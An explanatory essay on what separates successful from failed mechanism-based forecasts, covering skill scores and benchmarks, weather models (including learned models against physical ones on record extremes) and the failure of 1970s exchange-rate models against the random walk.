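# What Distinguished Successful from Failed Mechanism-Based Forecasts

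## What a mechanism-based forecast is and how it is scored

A meteorologist can forecast tomorrow's temperature in a town in two ways. She can measure an approaching cold front and use the physics of air to calculate how far the temperature will drop when it arrives. Or she can give the town's average temperature for that date over past decades. The first is a mechanism-based forecast, because she derives it from a causal account of how the system works. The second, which meteorologists call climatology, uses only past outcomes.

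Forecasters face the same choice when they predict the cost of a railway, next year's exchange rate, the world's population in 2050 or the progress of artificial intelligence. Some mechanism-based forecasts in these fields came true and others failed badly, though the causal explanations behind the failures were often just as persuasive. Explaining the difference requires a clear definition of the method and a fair way to score its results.

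### Case data and base rates

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) divides what a forecaster knows into case data and base-rate data. For an editor predicting the sales of a new novel, the case data are its plot, style and author, and the base-rate data are the sales of novels in general. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a class of past cases, called the reference class. Later writers called forecasting from case data the inside view and forecasting from base rates the outside view. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traces overoptimistic forecasts to the inside view. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) describes a full reference class forecast as picking a class of similar past projects, establishing the distribution of their outcomes, and placing the new project in that distribution.

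A naive forecast uses no mechanism, only a simple rule such as "no change" (which meteorologists call persistence) or "same as last year".

Most real forecasts mix these methods. Even an average for the date requires someone to decide how many past years still resemble the present, which is partly a causal judgment. Kahneman and Tversky saw the same difficulty in forecasting the novel's sales. The class of all hardcover novels has good statistics but bears little resemblance to the book in question. Books by the same author are a closer match, though the new one may sell more or fewer copies than any of them. For some questions, such as a 1977 forecast of the demand for nuclear energy in 2000, they thought there was hardly any relevant class, so the expert had to rely on case data alone.

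Kahneman and Tversky also proposed a way to combine an impression of a particular case with the average for its class. Suppose an editor's impression of a manuscript suggests sales of 12,000 copies, while books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. She believes that, given two manuscripts, she would pick the better seller 80% of the time. Doubling that proportion and subtracting one gives 0.6, a rough index of how predictable sales are. The forecast then moves six tenths of the way from the class average to her impression: 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. With no predictability, it would stay at 4,000. Kahneman and Tversky suggested this method to improve practice and said nobody had systematically evaluated it.

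The mixing has muddled the vocabulary. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, proposed that people stop using the phrase "outside view". He had found people using it for reference classes, but also for trend extrapolation, deference to experts and the feeling that a claim sounds too weird. One model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He worried that the good experimental record of reference classes was leading people to trust other methods that lacked such a record. Some readers replied that speakers usually make clear which method they mean, and that a term for reasoning from patterns is still useful. Kokotajlo's point still holds for scoring, because a forecast can't be used to judge a method if nobody can tell which method produced it.

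### Five parts that can fail

A mechanism-based forecast has five parts, and an error in any one of them can make it fail. In an invented example, engineers want to know when a town's taps will run dry. The reservoir holds 60 million cubic metres. The town draws 0.6 million a day and streams add 0.1 million, so the stock shrinks by 0.5 million a day and the engineers forecast dry taps on day 120.

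| Part | What the engineers got wrong | Day the taps fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Water also seeps through the dam, at 0.1 million cubic metres a day | 100 |
| Measured starting state | Silt fills a tenth of the basin, which leaves 54 million cubic metres of water | 108 |
| Outside inputs | Heavy rain doubles the flow of the streams | 150 |
| Feedbacks | At half full the town rations water, and use drops to 0.4 million a day | 160 |
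| Date or form of the outcome | The intake pipe sits above the last 5 million cubic metres | 110 |

In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes made the first two parts the conditions for a scientific weather forecast. Forecasters needed accurate knowledge of the atmosphere's present state and of the laws by which one state develops into the next.

A mechanism can have the wrong structure, like the water balance that omits seepage, or the right structure with the wrong parameter values. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (2025) examines the second case, in which the modeller knows the form of the equations but has to estimate their parameters. Its simulations used the same equations to generate the data, so the right parameters gave an error of zero, which isn't guaranteed with real data.

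Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that plans have their own structural weakness, because they succeed only if several things all go right. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs and the weather holds. If ten independent obstacles each have a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is about 40%, although a planner who considers them one at a time could dismiss them all.

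Outside inputs are quantities that the mechanism needs but does not generate, such as rainfall for the reservoir. The textbook section *Forecasting with regression* notes that predicting these inputs is often harder than predicting the outcome directly without them. A forecast based on a correct mechanism can therefore be less accurate than a naive forecast. Another section, *Forecasting data and methods*, lists this difficulty among the reasons to choose a model that uses only the past values of the series.

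A feedback is an effect of a process that changes the process's later course. Here the falling water level leads to rationing, which slows the fall. If the town rations because it has read the engineers' forecast, the forecast is also self-defeating, meaning that it fails because people acted on it.

The last row of the table shows a different kind of mistake. The water balance is right to the litre, but the engineers calculated when the reservoir would be empty instead of when the taps would stop, which is what the town wanted to know.

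### Accuracy and skill

A forecast can be accurate because the question was easy. Anyone can predict clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. For this reason meteorologists separate accuracy, which is closeness to the truth, from skill, which is the improvement in accuracy over a stated benchmark:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecast error}}{\text{benchmark error}}$$

The error is an average over many forecasts. One common choice is the mean absolute error, which *Mean Absolute Error (MAE)*, a reference page from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, defines as the sum of the misses, ignoring their sign, divided by the number of cases. The American Meteorological Society gives climatology and persistence as typical benchmarks. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast as accurate as the benchmark has a skill of 0. Skill has no lower limit, and a negative score means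 the user would have done better with the benchmark. In an exercise from EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, the benchmark temperature is off by 2 degrees on average and the forecaster has a skill of 0.25, so her forecasts are off by 1.5 degrees on average.

Skill can look much less impressive than accuracy. The guide *Forecast verification* gives a made-up year of rain forecasts that were right on 304 days out of 365, or 83%. But rain fell on only 105 days, so always forecasting "no rain" would have been right 71% of the time. The forecasts made 61 errors, compared with 105 for always forecasting "no rain", which gives a skill of about 0.42.

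How good a forecast looks depends on the benchmark. Persistence, which assumes that today's departure from the average will continue, is accurate at short range but not at long range, while climatology, which forecasts the average, is equally accurate at every lead time. Let σ be the typical departure of the temperature from its average, and r the correlation between today's departure and the departure on the target day. The root-mean-square error is σ for climatology and σ√(2(1 − r)) for persistence, so the two are equally accurate when r is one half. As r falls to zero, the error of persistence rises to √2 times that of climatology, because it is then the difference between two uncorrelated departures. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) therefore counts a forecast as useful only if it beats both.

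Even that may be too lenient. According to *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, a blend of the two is more accurate than either, but this long-known result has had little influence on how people score forecasts. The best blend moves a fraction r of the way from the average to today's value, the same correction that reduced 12,000 books to 8,800, and its error is σ√(1 − r²). When r is one half, a model with an error of 0.9σ has a skill of +0.10 against climatology or persistence but −0.04 against the blend, so the choice of benchmark can determine whether the mechanism appears to have succeeded.

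Skill usually shrinks as the lead time grows, and the skill horizon is the lead time beyond which a forecast no longer beats its benchmark. For forecasts of air pollution one to seven steps ahead, *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) defines the horizon as the longest lead with positive skill over persistence. Under this definition, a model that beat persistence only at step seven, by luck, would still have a horizon of seven steps. Beyond the horizon, using a mechanism can make a forecast worse than the benchmark. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) observes that existing physics-based weather systems often do substantially worse than climatology at long leads.

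### Separating a bad mechanism from bad inputs

The engineers' forecast that the taps would run dry on day 120 could come true even if their water balance was wrong. Suppose the dam was leaking 0.1 million cubic metres a day and heavy rain had doubled the flow of the streams, and the forecast included neither. The two errors would cancel, and the engineers might conclude that their water balance was right.

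An ex post test uncovers this by running the model on the inputs that actually occurred and scoring the result. With the true flow of the streams, the engineers' model gives day 150, so it was 30 days out and the rain had hidden the error. More often the test shows that the mechanism was sound and the forecast failed because of a bad guess about the inputs. The rules in *Forecasting with regression* allow the tester to use later values of the inputs but not of the outcome, and forbid fitting the model to data from the forecast period. If the forecaster knows every input in advance, as with public holidays in a model of beer production, the original and ex post forecasts are the same.

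The test can miss a feedback that the model leaves out. If the town rationed its water and the tester enters actual water use as an input, the model gives the correct answer, day 160, even though it contains nothing about rationing. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand which quantities lie outside the system. Any error that remains after the test could also come from the starting state, which must be checked separately.

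Hindsight can also affect retrospective tests. *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts* (2018), which proposes rules for comparing models of the whole economy, acknowledges that testers will probably use the latest version of each model, which later knowledge may have shaped. Agencies also revise economic statistics for years, and the survey *Forecasting* (2020) warns that testing with revised data may exaggerate how well a model would have done at the time. *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts* favors the latest figures but reports that the choice generally makes little difference. Revised figures seem better for judging what happened, but using them as a model's starting state gives it an unfair advantage, because forecasters didn't have them at the time.

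### When a forecast counts as vindicated

People call a forecast vindicated in at least four senses. It may have been right about the direction of change, its size, its date or the form the outcome took. Direction is the easiest to get right. Many reservoirs fall every summer, so someone can predict a fall without knowing any hydrology. If someone predicts that drought will make the taps fail in August, and they fail that month because a pump broke, the forecast was right about the date but wrong about the form.

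Probability forecasts are also hard to judge, because a single event can refute one only if the forecaster claimed certainty. The usual measure is the Brier score, which NOAA defines as the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, another gives 30%, and it rains, the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.49. But if the true chance was 30%, the second forecaster was right, even though she would score worse on about three such days in ten. Over many such days, she would average about 0.21 and the first forecaster about 0.37.

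Judging calibration takes many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each, anywhere from four to nine of them could easily happen. With a hundred events, the likely range narrows to about 61% to 79%. Such counts revealed strong overconfidence in the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed. When people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, the value typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature did not show this bias. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to the repetitive task and quick feedback.

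Calibration does not prove understanding, however. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts do not distinguish wet days from dry ones. *Forecast verification* cautions that even in a large sample, pooling unlike cases can hide differences in performance and inflate apparent skill.

### Five proposed explanations

Five explanations compete to account for why some mechanism-based forecasts succeeded and others failed.

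1. *A well-measured mechanism.* Forecasts succeeded where people had measured the causal relations and the starting state closely. Such models should do well in ex post tests even when the original forecast missed because of its inputs.
2. *A short horizon.* Small errors in the starting state and the inputs grow with time, so success depended mostly on how far ahead the forecaster looked. This is hard to tell apart from the first explanation, because people who forecast a day ahead also get to correct their models every day.
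3. *Quantitative exponential reasoning.* Forecasters did well when they calculated with growth rates and did not trust their sense of what was plausible. A quantity that doubles every two years is 32 times as large after ten; someone who extends the first two years' increase in a straight line expects it to be 6 times as large.
4. *Feedbacks included or ignored.* The failures left out a response, such as rationing or a price that reduces demand, and the successes either included it or concerned systems where it was weak.
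5. *Institutional incentives.* Forecasts went wrong where someone gained from a wrong number. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, distinguish planners who honestly fool themselves from promoters who understate costs to win approval. A reference class can correct the honest planner, while the promoter calls for transparency, accountability and better incentives.

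## Weather models against climatology

Weather forecasting is the longest-running test of the first two explanations, a well-measured mechanism and a short horizon, because forecasters compare their calculations with the weather every day. The first calculated forecast used a correct mechanism but gave an absurd result.

### The right equations with the wrong starting data

In 1904 Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather by calculation, using the laws of motion, heat and gases to work out each state of the atmosphere from the one before. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) call this proposal audacious in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*. At the time there were few routine observations and no computers, and nobody knew how predictable the weather was.

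The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson calculated a weather forecast by hand and published the result in 1922. He calculated that surface air pressure at a spot in central Europe would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, which is roughly the difference in pressure between the centre of one of the most violent hurricanes and a strong high-pressure system. The pressure hardly changed, so a naive forecast of "no change" would have been almost perfect.

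Decades later the Irish meteorologist Peter Lynch repeated Richardson's calculation and found that the fault lay in the starting data, not the equations. In the real atmosphere the winds and the pressure pattern are close to balance, so almost as much air flows out of any column as flows in. Richardson's wind and pressure figures were slightly out of balance, which led the equations to produce an enormous inflow of air. After Lynch adjusted the starting data to restore the balance, the same equations gave a pressure change of about 1 hPa.

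The first computer forecasts avoided the problem by using less physics. In 1950 a team from Princeton programmed ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, with simplified equations that described only the largest motions of the atmosphere. These equations left out the fast pressure waves that unbalanced data triggered. The runs were hindcasts, or "forecasts" of weather that had already happened. The first real-time forecasts followed in Stockholm in 1954. According to Bauer and colleagues, computers became powerful enough for the full equations only in the 1970s. The simplified equations were therefore more useful for about twenty years, because nobody could run the full ones in practice.

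### One day per decade

Forecasts have improved slowly and steadily since then. Bauer and colleagues report that forecasts for three to ten days ahead improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. In *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, Simmons and Hollingsworth (2001) found the same pace for the northern hemisphere between 1990 and 2001. They worked at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physical model is the usual standard of comparison.

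A run of weather that was easy to forecast could have produced a similar trend, so Simmons and Hollingsworth checked for it. Before ECMWF adopts a change to its system, it runs trials to measure how much the change reduces errors. For the changes of 1997 to 2000, the gains in the trials almost exactly matched the actual fall in one-day errors, which was nearly a third in the northern hemisphere.

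Comparing the two hemispheres helps separate the effect of the mechanism from the effect of the measurements. The same equations govern the air in both, but the southern hemisphere is mostly ocean and has far fewer weather stations and balloons. In the early 1980s, its three-day forecasts were only a little better than the northern hemisphere's five-day forecasts. Forecasting centres then learned to make better use of satellite data, and by 2001 the gap between the hemispheres had almost closed. Differences in how well the starting state was measured can explain both the gap and its closing, but the length of the forecast can't, because three days is an equally short horizon in both hemispheres.

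Bauer and colleagues describe a forecast that failed for the same reason. In February 2014 a six-day forecast for Europe had large errors, which they traced to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind observations. When they reran the forecast but kept that region close to the actual weather, the error over Europe fell by about half.

The gains have continued. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports the largest improvement in skill in over a decade and attributes it to upgrades at the end of 2024. Errors in ensemble forecasts, which combine many runs from slightly different starting states, fell by 10% for temperature and wind near the ground. Rain forecasts improved by only 0.5–1%. Signs of progress were weaker at three and four weeks ahead, and seasonal forecasts had only modest skill.

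### Why the horizon moves so slowly

Large reductions in error extend the skill horizon by only a few days because errors in the starting state grow exponentially. If they double every T days, a starting error e₀ becomes

$$e(t) = e_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

The forecast stops beating climatology when e(t) reaches σ, the typical departure from the average, which gives a horizon of

$$H = T \log_2(\sigma / e_0)$$

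Suppose that errors double every two days and the starting error is one sixteenth of σ. The error reaches σ after four doublings, so the horizon is eight days. If forecasters halve the starting error, the horizon grows by one doubling period, to ten days. To reach sixteen days, they would have to cut the original error by a factor of sixteen.

In practice growth slows down as errors become large. In the 21-day forecasts that Simmons and Hollingsworth examined, errors levelled off towards the end, close to the limit set by the natural variance of the atmosphere. The reason is that a bad forecast still shows realistic weather, only the wrong weather. Let ρ be the correlation between the forecast and actual departures from the average. If the forecast varies as much as the real weather does, its mean squared error is

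$$\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

As with persistence, the forecast beats climatology only when this correlation, ρ, exceeds 0.5. Multiplying the predicted departure from climatology by ρ keeps the forecast from ever doing worse than climatology.

| Correlation ρ | Skill of a full-variance forecast (2ρ − 1) | Skill after scaling down (ρ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
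| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.32 | −0.36 | 0.10 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 |

Meteorologists usually call a forecast useful while the correlation between predicted and observed departures from climatology is above 0.6, slightly higher than the level at which the forecast is only as accurate as climatology. Averaging an ensemble has much the same effect as scaling down the predicted departures, because features on which the runs disagree cancel out.

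The formula for H sets no upper limit, because with a fixed doubling time forecasters could always gain more days by measuring more precisely. But small errors may double faster than large ones. If the first halving of the initial error in the example added two days, the second one day, the third half a day and so on, all the halvings together would add less than four days, and the horizon would never reach twelve days. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed this kind of limit in 1969, and it is the stronger meaning of the "butterfly effect". ECMWF's record gives it some support, since Simmons and Hollingsworth found that the doubling time had become shorter as forecasts improved, especially on the first day.

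### Estimates of the limit

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the familiar forecast limit of about two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. The limit was extrapolated from an early global model in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate, errors grow sevenfold in two weeks, so the estimate assumed fairly large errors at the start. Lorenz's 1969 paper made the limit famous, but its model left out processes that matter for real weather, as Lorenz later acknowledged.

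More recent estimates of the limit are somewhat longer. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues calculated that a tenfold cut in errors in the starting conditions would extend skillful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Other researchers ran detailed models twice from almost identical states and found that the differences between the runs levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher put the limit for ensembles at about 23 days in 2015.

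Part of the disagreement is about what to forecast. Bauer and colleagues put the limit of prediction at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for high-impact weather and about a month for large-scale patterns. A forecaster who can't predict a thunderstorm for next Tuesday may still be able to predict that the week will be unusually wet.

### Starting states found with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim asked whether any starting state could give a good forecast beyond two weeks. They used GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind trained on past weather, and ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physical forecasting model. For each of 732 start times in 2020, they ran GraphCast from ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere and compared the forecast with the weather that followed. They calculated how small changes to the starting state would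 affect the total error and adjusted the state to reduce that error. They repeated these steps dozens of times, first fitting two days of weather and then extending the period by three days at a time.

At ten days, forecasts from the adjusted starts had on average 86% less squared error than those from the original starts, and the smallest improvement was 77%. For a subset of 61 start times, Vonich and Hakim fitted 32 days of weather with more precise arithmetic. The correlation for large-scale pressure patterns, the variable that did best, stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days. Their headline figure of 33 days uses a weaker standard, a correlation above about 0.32, which would rarely arise by chance in a sample of that size. As the table shows, a full-variance forecast with that correlation is clearly worse than climatology.

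Vonich and Hakim found the starting states by fitting them to the later weather, so the results were neither forecasts in the ordinary sense nor a fair ex post test. A standard correction learned from these cases would not have helped forecasters much, because adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%. The adjustments were mostly specific to each day's weather and lost most of their resemblance to one another within a day or two.

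It is also unclear how much closer the adjusted states were to the truth, because some of the changes may have compensated for GraphCast's own errors. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the same states to another learned model, Pangu-Weather. Its four-day error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) show that a starting state can produce the desired outcome without being the true one. They used a similar method to make small changes to the starting state for a forecast of Hurricane Fiona, a 2022 storm that travelled north over the Atlantic, and the model sent it west towards the US coast instead.

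Vonich and Hakim reply that their starting states had to reproduce 56 consecutive global weather maps, which is much harder to do by accident. They also compared the results with real weather, whereas earlier twin experiments compared a model with itself. They argue that no starting state should have worked if small errors always ruined the large-scale pattern within two weeks. This is a serious argument against a hard two-week limit for large-scale patterns, but a forecaster still has no way to choose among the many starting states that fit the day's observations.

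### Models that learn from past weather

GraphCast and Pangu-Weather are weather models trained on decades of ERA5 data, with no equations of motion. They predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state, and repeating that step gives a forecast for days ahead. Such models now generally outperform physics-based ones on standard accuracy scores. ECMWF began issuing forecasts from its own learned model in 2025 and reports errors 5–15% lower than its physics-based model's for most variables, out to 15 days. For rain, the gain is as much as one extra day of lead time.

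Learned weather models start from today's weather and carry it forward step by step, as Bjerknes proposed, whereas climatology ignores today's weather. Their success therefore doesn't show that base rates forecast better than mechanism. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, point out that the leading learned models also depend on physical models for their training data and usually for their starting states. If physical modelling got worse, the learned models would get worse too.

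Weather outside the range of the training data is a harder test. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind exceeded the local record for that month since 1979. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, counting each grid point and time separately. Most of the learned models beat ECMWF's physical model on ordinary days, but the physical model did better on the records at almost all lead times. The learned models predicted too few records, and the further the weather exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

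Three papers from October 2026 question this conclusion. All three note that the models were deterministic, meaning that they gave a single value, and were usually trained to minimize average error. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees and the record is 40. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 39, so the model never predicts a record, although it may contain all the information needed to give a 50% chance of one. Scoring only the days on which a record fell makes this worse, because a model that always predicted 42 would get a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues knew about this scoring problem and also scored the cases in which the forecast exceeded the record. The physical model still did better.

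*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) avoided the first problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles. In 2022, 39–45% of record heat values were higher than every run in ECMWF's physical ensemble, compared with 9–17% for the learned ensemble WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2 also had a 24% better Brier score for records at three days ahead. After a standard statistical correction, the physical ensemble missed records about as rarely as the learned ensembles did, though its Brier score was still worse. Much of the difference in missed records therefore came from biases that forecasters can correct using past errors.

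The result also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues first used ECMWF's own estimates of the weather at the time, which contained about 796,000 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contained about 623,000, and 317,000 appeared in both. When they switched to ERA5, the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 was ahead again, by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. The station comparison seems the most convincing, since neither model was built to reproduce those readings directly.

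*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned ensembles with the physical one at increasing distances beyond the old records. For heat, the learned models' advantage grew with distance, but mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. The physical ensemble forecast heat far beyond the record about eight times as often as it occurred. On the 28 occasions when such heat occurred, WeatherNext 2 was 18% less accurate than the physical ensemble, though this measure ignores false alarms and the sample is tiny. The results for wind were mixed. In a new comparison of single-value forecasts, the physical model still predicted the strength of record winds more accurately, whichever data set was used as the truth.

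Zhang is an author of the third paper, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It found that the physical model tends to win when evaluators score only the extremes that occurred, while learned models generally win on scores that also count false alarms. One such score can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss, so it favors models that are cautious about forecasting extremes. A warning service that considers a missed heatwave worse than a false alarm might reasonably prefer the physical model.

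### Outside past experience

Record-breaking weather in one place is only a mild test of extrapolation because, as Van Velthoven and colleagues observe, the training data may contain similar weather from elsewhere. GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that similar extremes in other regions may explain its success.

Tropical cyclones allow a stricter test, because researchers can remove the strong ones from the training data. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues did this in 2025 with FourCastNet, a machine-learning weather model. The version trained without any strong cyclones forecast ordinary weather about as well as the original, but it couldn't extrapolate from weaker storms to the most intense ones. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model retained some skill at forecasting them there, because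 it could apply what it had learned from other basins.

Models trained on all the available data have a related weakness. ECMWF's learned model predicts cyclone tracks substantially better than the physical model but tends to underestimate cyclone intensity. Beucler and colleagues link the underestimate to ERA5, which has errors in cyclone intensity. Consistent with this, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), a study of 178 cyclones, found that operational learned models kept a range of intensities close to ERA5's even after further training on a different data set. Rare tracks can also be difficult to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physical models overall but did worse on storms that turned abruptly.

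In October 2012 Hurricane Sandy turned west and struck the US East Coast, a turn that Hakim and Agrawal call unique. Forecasters relying on the tracks of earlier hurricanes would have had no reason to expect it, but Bauer and colleagues report that physical models showed Sandy's unusual path and strengthening eight days ahead. The equations of motion apply to an unprecedented storm just as they do to an ordinary one. Physical models therefore have their clearest advantage when nothing comparable has happened anywhere, provided that the starting data are good and the event falls within the skill horizon. For local heat records, where the training data include similar conditions from elsewhere, the evidence from 2026 no longer shows such an advantage.

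## Economic models against the random walk

Like weather forecasters, economists in the 1970s had causal equations. These explained exchange rates by money supplies, incomes and interest rates, and they fitted past data reasonably well. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested how well the equations predicted new data compared with a random walk. Changes in a random walk are unpredictable, so the best forecast for an exchange rate that follows one is its latest value.

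### Three models of the dollar

Meese and Rogoff tested three models, all of which start from the demand for money. If the US money supply grows faster than Germany's, the dollar should lose value against the mark. If US incomes grow faster, people need more dollars for their purchases and the dollar should gain. The flexible-price model assumes that prices adjust at once, so that the same goods always cost the same in both countries, a condition known as purchasing power parity. The sticky-price model lets prices adjust slowly, and the third model adds trade balances to it. One equation covers all three:

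$$s = a_0 + a_1(m - m^*) + a_2(y - y^*) + a_3(r - r^*) + a_4(\pi - \pi^*) + a_5 TB + a_6 TB^* + u$$

Here s is the logarithm of the dollar price of the foreign currency, m the money supply, y real income (both also in logarithms), r the short-term interest rate, π expected long-run inflation, TB the cumulated trade balance and u everything else. An asterisk marks the foreign country. The flexible-price model sets the last three coefficients to zero, and the sticky-price model only the last two.

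In the flexible-price model, a high US interest rate goes with expected inflation and a weak dollar, while in the sticky-price model, for given inflation expectations, it is a sign of tight money and strengthens the dollar.

Meese and Rogoff used monthly data from March 1973, when floating exchange rates began, to June 1981. They estimated each model on the data up to November 1976 and forecast the dollar's value against the mark, the pound, the yen and a trade-weighted average of ten currencies, at one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They re-estimated the models and made new forecasts as they added each later month of data. They scored the forecasts mainly by root-mean-square error. They also calculated the mean absolute error, in case a few extreme months dominated the result, and the mean error, which shows whether a model tends to forecast too high or too low.

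In the main comparison, none of the three models had a smaller root-mean-square error than the random walk for any currency at any horizon. The mean absolute error gave almost the same ranking. Meese and Rogoff got similar results from a variant that replaced money supplies with price levels, and the next table shows its errors in per cent.

| Exchange rate | Months ahead | Random walk | Flexible-price | Sticky-price | With trade balances |
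|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 1 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
| | 12 | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| | 12 | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Dollar/pound | 1 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
| | 12 | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 1 | 1.99 | 2.18 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
| | 12 | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

At twelve months the models all did worse than the random walk, with skill scores from −0.09 to −0.48. The random walk was also inaccurate, with a typical error of 18% for the yen a year ahead, so a good model had plenty of movement to explain. Purely statistical methods, which extrapolate from past values without economic theory, generally did no better than the random walk either.

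A few variants did beat the random walk. At twelve months, the sticky-price model's error for the yen against the mark was 16.0%, compared with 19.4% for the random walk. But Meese and Rogoff tried so many combinations of model, currency and horizon that luck alone could have produced some wins.

### Knowing the inputs did not help

This was an ex post test, meaning that the models' inputs were the money supplies, incomes, interest rates and trade balances that actually occurred. Bad forecasts of these inputs therefore can't explain the failure. Even someone who knew next year's values in advance would have done no better with any of these models than by forecasting "no change".

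One complication for the test is that money supplies and interest rates respond to the exchange rate, so they are not truly outside inputs. Suppose a panic that the model omits weakens the dollar, and the central bank raises interest rates in response. Given the high interest rate, the sticky-price model predicts a strong dollar. Meese and Rogoff (1983) acknowledged in a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, that the true inputs could make forecasts worse in such a case. They therefore also ran the sticky-price model on inputs predicted from the information available at the time, but it still failed to beat the random walk at horizons under twelve months.

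### Errors in the coefficients

A forecaster who has the right equation still has to estimate its coefficients, whereas the random walk has none. As a rule of thumb, estimating k coefficients from n independent observations raises the mean squared error by a fraction k/n. With six coefficients and the 45 months up to November 1976, the inputs would have to explain about 12% of the variance in exchange-rate changes for the model to match the random walk, so a correct model could lose because the sample was too short.

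The companion study tested this by taking the coefficients from economic theory and from earlier research on money demand. For example, Meese and Rogoff set the effect of relative money supplies to exactly one, as all three theories require. They tried five values between 0.5 and 1 for the effect of income on money demand, and they assumed that between a third and all of any departure from purchasing power parity would disappear within a year. They tested 150 combinations of coefficients for the flexible-price model, 330 for the sticky-price model and 660 for the model with trade balances. No combination beat the random walk at horizons shorter than twelve months for any of the three currencies, so estimation error cannot be the main explanation.

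The true coefficients may also have changed during the 1970s. Meese and Rogoff mention the two oil shocks, shifts in world trade and changes in government policy. They most suspected a change in the demand for money, on which all three models rest. From mid-1974 the standard US equation consistently underestimated how fast money circulated. When they compared US with foreign money demand, the equation failed tests of stability at all four dates they examined. But replacing money supplies with price levels did not fix the forecasts, and neither did using other measures of money. Forecasts for currency pairs without the dollar were little better overall. Meese and Rogoff never settled on a cause.

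### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason why coefficients in economic models change. People act on what they expect, and their expectations depend on government policy. A coefficient estimated under one policy therefore combines people's underlying behaviour with the expectations the policy created. When the policy changes, people revise their expectations and the old coefficient no longer applies. This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

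The standard example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to rise when unemployment is low and fall when it is high. In 1979 US inflation was in double digits and about to peak at nearly 15%. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, then brought it below 5% in three years under its chairman, Paul Volcker. Data from the 1960s implied that unemployment would rise by 8 percentage points, but it rose by almost 5, according to *The Phillips Curve* (Money, Banking and Financial Markets). One explanation is that people believed Volcker would bring inflation down and so expected less of it, which reduced the unemployment needed. This is only one episode, and an FRBSF Economic Letter (2002), from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, lists other possible reasons for the curve's instability, including changes in the labour force and in productivity.

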